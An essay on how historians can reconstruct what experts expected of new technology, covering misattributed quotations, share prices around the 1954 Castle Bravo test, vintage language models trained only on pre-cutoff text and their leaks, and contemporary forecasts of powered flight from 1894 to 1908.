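The British physicist Lord Kelvin supposedly declared that there was nothing new to discover in physics and that only more precise measurement remained. Today in Science History, a website that collects scientific quotations, searched for an original in print and found none. Even so, Futility Closet's *Three Strikes* (2007) places the remark in a speech to the British Association in 1900, and another version, with different wording, places it in a last lecture at Glasgow in 1899. Such details make a quotation look as if somebody has checked it, but the Futility Closet list also has Kelvin calling X-rays a hoax in 1883, twelve years before they were discovered.

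*In Defense of Lord Kelvin, Michelson, and the Physics of Decimals* (2016), a post on the physics blog 4 gravitons, identifies the line as a paraphrase of Albert Michelson, the American physicist famous for measuring the speed of light. The original comes from his July 1894 speech, *Some of the Objects and Methods of Physical Science*. Michelson began by warning that it is "never safe to affirm" that physics has no more marvels in store, then said it "seems probable" that most of the grand underlying principles were firmly established. "Probable" usually means something like 60% to 85%, and Michelson applied it only to most of the principles.

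The audience and motive also matter. Michelson was speaking at the dedication of a new physics laboratory in Chicago, and precise measurement was his speciality. He also repeated another physicist's remark that future truths would lie "in the sixth place of decimals". He used the phrase again in a 1903 book, quoted by Today in Science History, after giving examples of careful measurement revealing something unexpected, such as an anomaly in the weight of nitrogen. So he was partly arguing that measurement leads to discoveries. He still underestimated what was coming, since relativity and quantum theory soon replaced some of the principles he thought secure.

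Kelvin did give a lecture in 1900 about two "clouds" over physics, which BBVA OpenMind connects with the later arrival of relativity and quantum mechanics. This can make him seem prescient instead of foolish, but the sourcing is hardly better. Passon, a physicist at the University of Wuppertal, checked thirteen quotations of the lecture in textbooks and popular science and found every one inaccurate in some way.

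### Share prices as evidence

Old share prices avoid many of these problems because they have exact dates and the buyers were risking their own money. In the best-known attempt to infer beliefs from them, Armen Alchian, an economist at the RAND Corporation, tried in the early 1950s to find out which metal the hydrogen bomb's designers were using. The colleagues who knew would not tell him, so he looked up which companies produced the likely metals, followed their share prices and concluded that it was lithium. RAND suppressed his memo, and no copy survives.

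In *The stock market speaks*, Newhard (2014) rebuilt the study from prices in the *Wall Street Journal*. He chose four companies. All but American Smelting, the only listed producer of thallium, were small or specialised enough for one metal to matter. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested Castle Bravo, its first hydrogen bomb with solid lithium fuel. The table shows how prices changed in the two months before the test and the ten months after.

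| Company and metal | 31 December 1953 to 26 February 1954 | 26 February to 30 December 1954 |
|---|---|---|
| Lithium Corporation (lithium) | +73% | +224% |
| Beryllium Corporation (beryllium) | +10% | +49% |
| American Smelting (thallium) | +2% | +57% |
| Metal Hydrides (thorium) | −12% | +84% |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | +5% | +36% |

Newhard infers that knowledge of the secret fuel gradually reached investors. The prices show only that buyers came to expect much larger profits from one lithium producer. As with the lighting company's budget, a price combines the chance of success with the size of the payoff, so it doesn't reveal how likely anyone thought the bomb was to work.

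The study also contains an example of faulty memory. Alchian recalled that the shares rose from $2 or $3 in August 1953 to about $13 in December, and that he circulated his memo in January. But the shares ended the year at $5.125 and did not reach $13 until 23 March, three weeks after the test. He may well have picked lithium in January, but he had seen a much smaller rise than he remembered. Newhard can show that the prices pointed to the right metal but can't check what the lost memo contained.

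Struby (2024), in *Explosive returns*, tested whether the rise in late 1953 was bigger than chance would explain. The method, called an event study, starts with an earlier period that seems normal and uses it to estimate the share's usual weekly return and the usual spread around it, σ. Each later week's abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one. After n weeks, the test statistic is

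t = (sum of the abnormal returns) / (σ√n).

Suppose a share's weekly return normally averages zero, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and the share then gains 3% a week for nine weeks. The gains sum to 27, σ√n is 4 × √9 = 12, and t is 27/12 = 2.25. A t above about 2 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

With January to July 1953 as the normal period, Lithium Corporation passed this mark in mid-November and mostly stayed above it until mid-December. When Struby ended the normal period in June instead, the result no longer met the 5% standard. When the normal period also included the last nine months of 1954, the rise was generally not significant until the end of March 1954, after the test. This is therefore fairly weak evidence that investors knew in advance, even though lithium was the right answer.

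There are other possible explanations for the rise. On 30 November 1953 the company reported earnings of 26 cents a share for the first nine months of the year, up from 3 cents a year earlier, and Struby suggests that people who knew this early may have been buying. Most lithium went into products such as greases and ceramics, and demand for those was growing. By 28 January 1954 the *Wall Street Journal* had also called lithium "the key" to a new hydrogen bomb and named its three main producers, so some of the gains before the test may have come from investors who read the newspaper.

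This method needs a listed company that depends on one technology. Newhard left out DuPont and Westinghouse because their interests were too broad, and many inventors have worked for firms like these or for universities. There is also a selection problem. People retell Alchian's story because he was right, and nobody knows how many analysts studied share prices and confidently picked the wrong metal.

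### What never reached the archive

Alchian's memo is one of many documents that no longer exist. In 1951 the BBC recorded talks by five British computer pioneers, including Hartree and Alan Turing. The recordings are lost, but transcripts survive. Accidental losses like these probably favour neither optimists nor pessimists. A more serious bias is that archivists want the papers of famous people, and people become famous by succeeding. A chemist who doubted an idea, tried it for a year and moved on may have left nothing. Colleagues who shared an office had little reason to write to each other. Any language model trained on the surviving text has the same gaps.

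Opinions are also lost more easily than machines. The foreword to Thomas (1965), in *Computers*, includes a complaint that few historians were documenting the computer revolution, and a remark that it was much easier to count the computers in use.

One partial remedy is to start from a list of people instead of documents. *Large Scale Digital Calculating Machinery* (1947) lists the names and employers of people who attended a Harvard symposium, among them mathematicians, telephone engineers, a rear admiral and a law student. A researcher could draw a random sample from such a list, look for whatever each person wrote about computers that year, and report how many left no writing on the subject. The list still omits anyone who stayed away because they thought computers were unpromising.

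Surviving public statements may also be more hopeful or more cautious than the speaker really was. In the 1950s, when machines did 5% of office work, IBM, which sold the machines, saw no reason why businesses could not mechanise more than 35% of it, according to TIME's *The Brain Builders*. Inventors who fear ridicule, or who don't want to alert a rival, have reason to sound more cautious than they are. The best check on either kind of statement is a private letter from the same month. Some speakers also hint at what they won't say outright. In April 1954 a sales executive at Foote Mineral, another lithium producer, said that his firm was ready to supply the government and that listeners could draw any conclusion they wished.

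Secrecy distorts the public record more systematically. After Castle Bravo, the Atomic Energy Commission announced only that it had detonated "an atomic device". Newhard recounts that ten days after the test, the *New York Times* was still reporting that the hydrogen bomb was yet to come. A subject's absence from print is just as hard to interpret. Specialists may have lost interest in it, or they may have agreed to stop publishing, as nuclear physicists did during the Second World War.

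Experts' actions can sometimes fill gaps in the record of what they believed. The designers of Castle Bravo expected a yield of five or six megatons and got fifteen, because they had missed a reaction in one form of lithium. Fallout reached American servicemen at what the planners had considered a safe distance. Where the planners put those men is evidence of what they expected, even if they said something different in public.

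### Searching with the words of the time

Many of the documents are now online. Google Books, HathiTrust and the Internet Archive hold scanned books and journals. The Library of Congress's Chronicling America, the British Newspaper Archive, Australia's Trove and France's Gallica hold newspapers. Google Patents and the European Patent Office's Espacenet cover patents, and the American Institute of Physics has a large collection of interviews with physicists. Records of parliamentary debates are useful for exact dates. Hansard (1966), for example, records that the Lords resumed a debate at seven minutes past four on 2 March, with Lord Bowden speaking about universities and computers.

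Modern search terms work badly in these collections. Before 1940, "computer" meant a clerk with a hand calculating machine, according to *Early British Computers* (Lavington, 1980). Searching 1930s sources for the word mostly finds people and may miss the machines, which had other names. They were called "large scale digital calculating machinery" at the Harvard symposium and "automatic computing machines" at the Sydney conference, and Bowden noted in the preface to a book on the subject that most people had heard of "Electronic Brains".

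A good way to start is to take one document that is certainly about the subject, copy out the terms its author used, and search for those. The results will contain further terms, and after a few rounds the searches stop turning up new ones. Names of people, firms and laboratories are useful because they change less than technical vocabulary. Searching for a single phrase can miss earlier sources. In the patent story, a search for "everything that can be invented" alone would go back no further than the joke of 1899, but O'Toole found a version from 1883 in which the "inventive power of the human mind had reached its limit".

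A search may also find nothing because the software misread the page. Poor scans, old typefaces and words split across two lines cause errors, and small print is especially prone to them. Struby found many of the share prices in the online *Wall Street Journal* too blurred to read and went back to microfilm.

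## Asking language models trained only on old text

Researchers can also use the scanned books and newspapers that historians search to train a language model, a program that learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. A vintage language model is trained only on text written before a chosen date. A researcher could ask a model with a 1926 cutoff about the prospects of a cold-light lamp. The answer should in principle be free of hindsight, but later knowledge gets into the model by several routes, and it is hard to tell whose opinion the answer represents.

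### Why an ordinary model can't play a person of 1913

Telling a modern chatbot to answer as an engineer of 1913 does not remove what it learned from text written in the century since, though it would be much easier than training a model only on old text. *History LLMs* (Göttlich, Loibner and Voth) compares the chatbot to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who can't un-know the war that followed. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) adds that prompting is especially unreliable when the later knowledge is only causally connected to the question. For example, a chatbot playing a banker of 1913 might never mention the First World War but still show more interest in Serbia than a banker of the time would have.

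Modern knowledge sometimes leaks obviously into a model's imitation of the past. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) asked modern models to write as if in 1914. Up to 20% of the outputs contained disclaimers such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that", which nobody in 1914 would have written.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tests how much a modern model relies on recognising the story. The model had to pick which of two rival accounts was the real scientific reinterpretation, for example quasicrystals or the more conventional explanation that the chemist Linus Pauling preferred. It was right 87% of the time when the episodes had their usual names and 48%, about chance, when the researchers renamed everything. However, accuracy on two invented episodes also fell from 83% to 25%, so the names must have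 helped in some way other than by triggering memory of the history.

Disguising the event is therefore one possible remedy, as it was for human coders. *SocietyBench* (2026) replaces every name and shifts every date before asking a model to forecast what happened next. But disguise may fail for technical subjects. In the renaming test, the model still identified relativity every time, because the theory's central formula is recognisable even when its symbols are renamed.

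### How to build a vintage model

The alternative is to train a new model from scratch, as Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) did with TypewriterLM in *A Language Model from 1913*. They collected 54 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of English from 1700 to 1913, almost 98% of them from books in Harvard's library. They then deleted later additions, including library ownership stamps, web addresses and editors' credits. They also built the model's list of tokens from the old text, since a ready-made list would contain modern vocabulary.

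The next step is pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. A pretrained model can only continue a text, so developers normally train it on example conversations to make it answer questions. But modern chat transcripts would bring back the knowledge and attitudes the developers had excluded.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, took their first examples from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. Luo and colleagues were stricter, requiring every word of an example answer to appear in the old passage it came from, apart from common function words such as "the". Claude Opus, a modern model, wrote questions to fit 1,000 of these answers, and people checked them for later knowledge. The pre-1913 model then learned from those examples to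 write questions itself, producing another 287,860 question-answer pairs.

The table compares three of the larger models. Göttlich's group in Zurich made Ranke-4B, whose figures come from Feedbagel's *History-LLMs Project*, a summary of the project's documentation.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens, from a dated collection of 600 billion | 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 or 1946 |
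| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens of English, nearly all from books | 1913 |
| talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens, mainly English, from books, newspapers, journals, patents and case law | end of 1930 |

Ranke-4B's five versions are useful for measuring belief at several dates, because a researcher can ask each the same question. For recent breakthroughs, a researcher could use ChronoGPT, which *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists as a family with a separate model for every year from 1999 to 2024. The developers chose talkie-1930's cutoff because American copyright had expired on works up to that date, not because of any invention.

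### Measuring surprise

Levine and colleagues used talkie to test how well a vintage model anticipates the future. They measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day" were to the model, and averaged the results by decade. Surprise rose after the 1930 cutoff, most sharply for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

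"Surprise" here is a property of the text. If the model gives a whole description the probability P, then

bits per byte = −log₂(P) / (length of the description in bytes).

In plain English text, each letter, space or punctuation mark is one byte, so the phrase "cold lamp lit" is 13 bytes long. Suppose the model gives "cold" a probability of 1/16, "lamp" after "cold" 1/64, and "lit" after both 1/8. These probabilities correspond to 4, 6 and 3 bits, because 16 is 2⁴, 64 is 2⁶ and 8 is 2³. The total is 13 bits over 13 bytes, or 1 bit per byte. If "cold lamp" had almost never appeared in an older model's training text and that model gave "lamp" a probability of only 1/1,024, the word would take 10 bits instead of 6, raising the average to 17/13, or about 1.3 bits per byte.

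Luo and colleagues ran a similar test on 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines. The base version of talkie averaged 1.14 bits per byte for events before its cutoff and 1.61 for events after it. Llama 3.1, a modern model, scored roughly the same across decades, so descriptions of later events are not harder for every model to predict.

These numbers confirm that the cutoff had an effect, but they are not forecasts. For a 100-byte description, the gap between 1.14 and 1.61 bits per byte adds up to 47 bits, which makes the later text about 100 trillion times less probable under the model. That ratio is not a plausible estimate of how much less likely the events of the 1950s were than those of the 1920s.

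Part of the problem is that the score depends on how an event is worded. The model divides an event's probability among every possible way of describing it, so any one sentence gets only a small share. New names and words also raise the score. A predictable election looks surprising if the winner was unknown in 1930, whereas a startling event described in familiar words may not. This may explain the plateau, since once most of the names are unfamiliar, another 30 years can't make them much more so.

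To get a probability for the lamp, the researcher would have to compare outcomes. They could ask the model whether anyone would demonstrate one by 1936, compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no", and repeat this with different phrasings. They would then have to check the model's calibration on many other questions. *Hindcast* (2026) describes a similar method for recent events. It replays old prediction-market questions, lets the model search only an archive from before the outcome, and scores the probability it gives. Levine and colleagues call their experiment an early attempt and plan better forecasting tests.

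### Leaks, bad scans and modern judges

Levine and colleagues filtered out documents containing word sequences that looked too modern, but the filter missed some. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed several New Deal laws. It also produced some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

Later text can get into the training data in many ways. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* gives the example of a 1925 book with a new preface in its 1960 edition. Luo and colleagues traced two of their own leaks to library catalogues, which may date a whole series by its first volume. An early version of TypewriterLM described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because the *Journal of the House of Representatives* began in 1789. Another answer, about the founding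 of Czechoslovakia in 1918, probably came from a series on mineral resources that began in 1882. Scientific journals are also series, so this dating error is especially dangerous in a study of inventions.

To estimate how common leaks were, Luo and colleagues asked the vintage models about 1,744 events. The chat version of talkie gave some correct information beyond what was in the question for about nine of the 1,025 events after its cutoff (0.9%). But it did so for only 53% of the events before its cutoff, and TypewriterLM's best version did so for only about 20% of the events before its own. Since the models fail to recall so much of their training text, that text may also cover later events that they fail to recall when asked. One leaked article about fission could ruin a study of what physicists expected in 1938, even if the overall leak rate were tiny.

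Scanning errors make the models weaker as well as harder to check. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on text from conventional scanning software reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Modern AI transcription is more accurate, but they found it tends to insert modern facts into the old pages.

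Modern models also shaped how talkie converses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated its answers, and training towards higher ratings raised the average from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. A final round of training used conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. After this process, an earlier version of talkie wrote in bulleted lists, like a web article. A judge that also favoured opinions which now seem sensible would do more harm, because that bias is harder to notice than bullet points. A researcher can check for it by asking the model the same questions before and after its conversation training.

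### Sounding like the period

Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens tested whether methods cheaper than training a model only on old text could at least reproduce period style. They gave models passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, asked for continuations, and used another program to estimate when each continuation was written. They then scored how much the distribution of estimated dates differed from that of genuine passages, with 0 meaning identical. GPT-4o scored 0.31 with one example passage and 0.35 with twenty, so more examples did not help. GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, scored 0.006. A modern model with extra training on about two thousand period passages did just as well, at 0.002.

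Expert readers were harder to fool. When the researchers showed them four answers to the same question and asked which one came from a real period source, they chose the real one 56% of the time, the modern model with extra period training 30%, and the two ordinary models a combined 14%. Readers were much less reliable when judging answers one at a time, since even those who had studied the period often had to look up what people knew in 1914.

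Modern models have since become much better at this. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. When models had to write passages that suited a particular author and period, GPT-5.6 scored 71.7, GPT-6 Astra 71.4 and the chat version of talkie 32.9, on a scale where genuine passages average about 90. But the base version of talkie narrowly came first when the test compared the probability each model gave to authentic answers with the probability it gave to wrong or anachronistic ones. That test matters more for reconstructing beliefs, though no model scored well enough on it to be a firm basis for research.

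Matching a period's style also doesn't remove a model's hindsight. GPT-6 Astra can usually match the style of a given year to within about four years, but its training text covers what happened afterwards. The benchmark's makers noticed that modern models exaggerate the ways old prose differs from today's norms, adding "thees and thous" or making women too pious. For the same reason, a model imitating an engineer of 1900 could be too scornful of flying machines, which would reinforce the myth that every expert thought flight was impossible.

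### Whose opinion is it?

Poibeau (2026) argues in *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* that even a model with no leaks and perfect style would represent the surviving archive rather than the minds or populations of the past. He separates claims about texts, discourse and populations. For the lamp, a claim about texts might be that the surviving articles of 1926 often mention wasted heat. A claim about discourse would be that engineers commonly used wasted heat as an argument for cold light. A claim about a population would be that most engineers expected a lamp within ten years, which needs evidence about how the writers compare with everyone who wrote nothing.

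The archive's biases are easy to see in talkie. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* reports that when the historian Benjamin Breen asked 70 copies of it for their profession, age and home, they were overwhelmingly male and surprisingly often Londoners. He also asked 100 copies what year it was, and the median answer was around 1860. One answer named James Buchanan, who left office in 1861, as president. A cutoff is only the latest possible date of the text, so an answer about how an invention's prospects looked in 1930 may repeat an opinion from 70 years earlier. When asked about 2026, talkie predicted that steamships would travel between London and New York in ten days, although by 1930 the fastest liners crossed the Atlantic in about five.

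For technological surprises, the most serious gap in the training text is the inner circle, whose members often put their real expectations in letters and notebooks. These seldom appear in collections of printed books, and a filter based on publication dates removes even those that were published later. The Wright brothers' letters to Octave Chanute appeared in a full edition only in 1953, so a careful filter would remove that edition from the training data of a 1913 model. The remaining text is closer to the views of adjacent experts and the press.

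A single answer can also support opposite conclusions. When someone asked talkie whether a second world war was coming, it answered no, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", but added that a spark could start a conflagration at any moment. A historian could quote either part as evidence of what people expected in 1930, but neither is reliable because some facts about the real war had leaked into the model.

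### What the method can add now

Vintage models are already useful for finding things to look up. A researcher could ask one for fifty objections to cold light, take the unfamiliar ones and search the archive for their vocabulary. The researcher would then use any article that raises an objection, such as one from 1924, as the evidence and discard objections that appear nowhere. Breen likewise sees these models as new ways to explore the sources and warns against using them as a replacement.

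A more ambitious use is to test whether an idea could have been discovered from what was known at the time. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) describes setting up this test by giving the model only earlier observations and the requirement that theories be consistent, and notes that the Machina Mirabilis project recently attempted it. The training text for AlphaNeural's model *gpt1905 d34* ends just before special relativity, so it covers Lorentz's theory of the electron but not Einstein's answer to it.

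If a leak-free model succeeded, this would be good evidence that the necessary pieces were already in print, but it would not show that anyone at the time was likely to put them together. Failure means very little at present because the models are weak. On an easy test of school science, TypewriterLM gets 43% and talkie gets 56%, while guessing would get about 25%. After seeing examples of computer programs, talkie could write a few one-line programs, including one that decoded a cipher by changing a plus sign to a minus. That is impressive for a model trained on almost no text about digital computers, but it is much easier than discovering relativity.

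Larger models would make failures more informative. Levine and colleagues hoped to release a model at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in summer 2026, but their project page still listed it as forthcoming in mid-September. Two projects from October 2026 extended the method to other languages. *Wieszcz-XIX* used 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* presented a model of Classical Chinese. The Chinese project used a modern language model to help date its books, so dating errors could let later text into the training data.

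Researchers should test a vintage model's answers against real documents before treating the answers as evidence of what people believed. For the lamp, this would mean collecting letters and articles dated 1926, keeping them out of the training text, and checking whether the model reproduces their range of views. The test should include comparison cases as well as famous breakthroughs.

A model's score also has to be compared with the right baseline. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave models only a date and asked about economic growth. They scored how often a model ranked a true case above a false one, so guessing would give 0.5. Models that could not have read about the outcomes still scored up to 0.64 from general expectations about dates and eras. A vintage model that scores 0.64 on questions about inventions may therefore have no particular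 insight into them, and a modern model's score of 0.70 does not all come from hindsight. Levine and colleagues built the nearest thing to a controlled comparison, a "modern twin" with the same design as talkie but trained on web text. The twin still differs from talkie in more than its cutoff, because web pages cover different subjects and contain no errors from scanning old print.

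## Powered flight, 1894 to 1908

On 17 December 1903 Wilbur and Orville Wright, who ran a bicycle business in Dayton, Ohio, made four powered flights near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. *The Achievement of Flight*, a chapter from a history of NASA's work on aerodynamics, reproduces the telegram Orville sent their father that day. Orville wrote that the machine started from level ground "with engine power alone" into a 21-mile-an-hour wind. The event threshold here is a flight like these, in which a heavier-than-air machine carries a person, takes off and stays up under its own power, and responds to its controls.

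Two earlier achievements fall short of that threshold. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Five Smart Men Who Didn't Invent the Airplane* (1990) describes a huge steam-driven machine built by Hiram Maxim, inventor of the automatic machine gun. In 1894 it rose a few inches from its track and broke a guard rail. Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, flew unmanned steam-powered models in 1896. The threshold also excludes regular passenger services, which came much later and which several famous doubters had in mind.

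### What people wrote at the time

Octave Chanute, a railway and bridge engineer, had collected reports of flying experiments for decades. His *Conclusion* (1894) to *Progress in Flying Machines* divided flight into ten problems, including lift, the engine, balance, steering, take-off and landing. He thought experimenters had roughly solved several of them, mostly since 1889. He now considered balance the most important and difficult, because almost every practical trial had failed for lack of it. A survey by the retired Dutch engineer Fijnje, published in English the same year, was also optimistic.

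Some private opinions survive in letters to Baden Baden-Powell, a British army officer who built kites large enough to lift a man and who revived Britain's Aeronautical Society. Pritchard (1956), in *Major B. F. S. Baden-Powell, Honorary Fellow*, prints several of them, including one from December 1896 in which Lord Kelvin refuses to join the society. According to Today in Science History, Kelvin's famous line "Heavier than air flying machines are impossible" has no known authentic source. The letter is genuine and nearly as blunt, but in it Kelvin says what he expects of the experiments then under way and does not claim that physics forbids flight. Even the society's supporters were losing interest. Six of the eleven members of its council had just resigned, and by March 1897 it had only 39 members.

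The other statements are public. Futility Closet's *Unquote* (2012) reprints the view of George Melville, engineer-in-chief of the US Navy, and *visions of air-ships hovering over a doomed city* (2011) excerpts a book of forecasts by George Sutherland. The novelist H. G. Wells made his forecast in *Anticipations*, first published in 1901. In September 1901, the astronomer Simon Newcomb published an article against flight, *Is the Airship Coming?*, and Wilbur Wright gave a speech to engineers in Chicago, *Some Aeronautical Experiments*. The press views come from The Spectator in London and a New York Times editorial, *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*.

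| Date | Who | Group | Stated expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1894 | Chanute | inner circle | Flight "perhaps at no very distant day", once someone solved balance |
| 1894 | Fijnje | adjacent expert | An "early successful solution", in his translator's summary |
| August 1894 | Edwin Arnold, newspaper editor, in a private letter | press | Sure to come, but too far off to discuss its effects |
| December 1896 | Kelvin, in a private letter | other fields | "Not the smallest molecule of faith" in anything except balloons |
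| April 1897 | Baden-Powell | inner circle | Aircraft, perhaps including airships, "very probably" prominent in the next great war |
| 1898 | US Army and Navy board | funder | Recommended $50,000 for Langley to build a machine that could carry a man |
| 1901 | Melville | other fields | A "commercial solution" no nearer than it was ages ago |
| 1901 | Sutherland | press and public | "Misdirected ingenuity", because staying up takes too much power |
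| 1901 | Wells | press and public | A successful aeroplane "very probably before 1950" |
| September 1901 | Newcomb | other fields | Carrying even one man requires a new metal or a new force |
| September 1901 | Wright | inner circle | Only balance and steering still stand in the way |
| October 1902 | The Spectator | press | The "real future" lies with machines heavier than air |
| 9 October 1903 | New York Times | press | One million to ten million years |

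This table can't show what share of experts believed in flight, partly because people reprinted many of these statements because they were striking. But the doubters were mostly eminent people who worked on other things, while the people building gliders and kites were hopeful. Their hope is weak evidence by itself. People rarely spend years on a problem they think is hopeless, so those working on a technology that never arrives are usually hopeful too.

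Several doubters questioned the value of flight. Sutherland objected that a flying machine, unlike a vehicle on the ground, needs power to hold itself up. Chanute agreed with much of this. He expected flying machines to carry three to ten passengers and never to compete with railways or ships on cost. Wells expected someone to fly, but he also doubted that flight would change transport much.

The editorial's estimate that a flying machine would take millions of years to evolve was a joke, so researchers should not count it as a forecast. The newspaper printed the editorial two days after Langley's full-sized machine fell into the Potomac with its pilot aboard, and the writer also mocked the pilot's cork jacket.

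### Newcomb's scaling argument

Newcomb gave the most detailed case against flight. He asked readers to imagine two flying machines "exactly alike", except that one was twice as large in every dimension. Weight grows with the cube of a machine's length and wing area with the square, so the larger machine weighs eight times as much but has only four times the wing area. Each square foot of its wing therefore has to carry twice the load. Newcomb concluded that the smallest machine would fly first, and that a watchmaker would make it and it would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

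The scaling law is correct. For a given wing shape and angle, lift is proportional to the wing area and to the square of the speed, v. In level flight lift equals weight, so

k × L² × v² = w × L³, and therefore v² = (w/k) × L,

where k and w are constants for the design. A copy of twice the size has to fly √2 times as fast, or about 41% faster. Its drag grows in proportion to its weight, and power is drag times speed, so it needs 8 × 1.41, or about 11 times the power. The Wrights had run into this problem as children. Kelly (1943), in *The Wright Brothers*, a biography that Orville checked, describes how Wilbur built larger copies of a toy helicopter and found that the bigger they were, the less they flew.

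But the size at which this law makes flight impossible depends on how much power and strength a small machine has to spare, which Newcomb never calculated. Chanute had used the same law seven years earlier to conclude that inventors should build the smallest machine that could carry one man. He then worked out whether an existing engine could drive it. From experiments with models, he estimated that each horsepower could keep 100 pounds in level flight on fixed wings. The structure and the pilot would take up half of this, leaving 50 pounds per horsepower for the engine and fuel. Maxim had already built a steam engine that weighed 8 pounds per horsepower, and the Australian experimenter Lawrence Hargrave had one at 10.7. Climbing would take more power than level flight, but engines this light still left a wide margin.

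Newcomb wrongly assumed that a large machine had to be a scaled-up copy of a small one, with wings that got their stiffness from a solid material. He considered thinner wings but objected that they would be too weak. He wanted a metal sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick, as stiff as a board and weighing no more than a ton, or about half a pound per square foot. Glider builders could make lighter wings without any new discovery by stretching cloth over light frames, and Chanute braced the two wings of his 1896 glider like a bridge. In 1894 he had estimated that a complete machine for one man, without an engine, need weigh only 40 or 50 pounds. Spread over the 151 square feet of wing on a glider that had already carried a man, this is about a third of a pound per square foot.

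He also assumed that an aeroplane would fall "like a wounded bird" if its engine stopped. *The Prospects for Flying*, a newspaper report on a second article Newcomb published on 22 October 1903, shows that he still considered the scaling law the most fundamental obstacle. In that article he asked how a pilot could ever land, since only speed kept the machine in the air. But an unpowered machine can keep its speed by losing height, and glider pilots had been landing this way for over ten years.

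His historical argument was better. He wrote that past wonders are a poor reason to expect "a wonder long sought and never found", and a long run of failures is evidence that a problem is hard. But nearly all the failures came when engines were far too heavy for flight. When Chanute introduced Wilbur's speech in Chicago, he said that the lightest steam engines had gone from 60 pounds per horsepower to 10 in fifteen years, and that gas engines now weighed as little as 12.5. The failures of earlier centuries were weak evidence of what an inventor could do with these engines.

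### The signals available

The public could see that engines were getting lighter, but whether this made flight seem closer depended on the machine an observer had in mind. In the 1880s Thomas Edison tested rotors for a kind of helicopter, concluded that he needed an engine weighing no more than three or four pounds per horsepower, and soon gave up. Even the engines of 1901 were far too heavy by that standard, but Chanute thought that fixed-wing machines could fly with engines several times heavier than Edison's limit.

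Further evidence came from Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer who made some 2,000 glides before he died in a crash in 1896. He travelled more than 1,000 feet in a few of them. The glides showed that wings of a practical size could carry a man, but his death suggested that controlling them could be deadly. Wilbur Wright was more hopeful, because he calculated that Lilienthal had spent only about five hours in the air in five years and inferred that nobody had yet had enough practice.

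Langley's model flew half a mile on 6 May 1896, and another flew about three quarters of a mile that autumn. These flights showed that an engine could keep a winged machine in the air. Kelvin wrote his letter seven months after the May flight, and five years after the flights, Newcomb predicted that the first flyer would carry no more than an insect. However, Chanute had warned in 1894 that no model could settle the question, because models did not show how a full-sized machine would behave in wind or how a person would take off and land. The flights should have made observers more confident that someone would eventually fly, but they were much weaker evidence of how soon.

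Government funding is weaker evidence of what experts believed. A board recommended $50,000 for Langley in 1898, as war with Spain approached, when a military flying machine may have seemed worth funding even if it was unlikely to work. The money made Langley's project famous, and so did its crashes on 7 October and 8 December 1903. Langley blamed the first crash on a part that had caught on the launching gear. The second came only nine days before the Wrights' success, but neither crash was much evidence about the Wrights' chances, because their machine had different wings, controls and launching equipment.

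The Wrights' own measurements were the most informative evidence. According to Lilienthal's published tables of lift, the wings of their 1900 glider should have carried a man at an angle of 3° in a wind of 21 miles an hour. When they tried it, the angle was closer to 20°, even in a wind of about 25 miles an hour, but the glider had much less drag than they expected. In 1901 they almost doubled the wing area, to 308 square feet, but the new glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. That autumn they built a wind tunnel and measured the lift of small wings themselves.

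By the end of 1902, the Wright brothers' gliding results were good. On 4 December, Baden-Powell told the Aeronautical Society about a letter from Chanute, who had just watched their new glider. It came down at angles of 6° to 7° and supported 125 to 160 pounds per horsepower. Chanute added that he was "changing" his views on whether to fit a motor.

A glider can reveal how much power an aeroplane will need because gravity is doing the engine's work. A machine of weight W moving at speed v down a slope of angle γ uses up energy at the rate

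P = W × v × sin γ.

A glider flying at 25 miles an hour, or 36.7 feet per second, and descending at an angle of 6.5° loses 36.7 × 0.113, or about 4.15 feet of height, every second. One horsepower is 550 foot-pounds per second, so it can support 550/4.15, or about 133 pounds. A 600-pound aeroplane that glided equally well would need 4.5 horsepower to fly level. Doubling this to allow for climbing and propeller losses gives 9 horsepower. At 15 pounds per horsepower, the engine would weigh 135 pounds.

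Anyone in the audience could have made this calculation a year before the first flight. The audience included Maxim and Charles Rolls, who later co-founded Rolls-Royce, and the Smithsonian reprinted the address in Washington. The calculation leaves out control, which the Wrights had tested in many glides but which a distant reader had to take on trust. Still, by December 1902 the evidence had reached well beyond the brothers and Chanute.

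### Did Wilbur Wright think flight was fifty years away?

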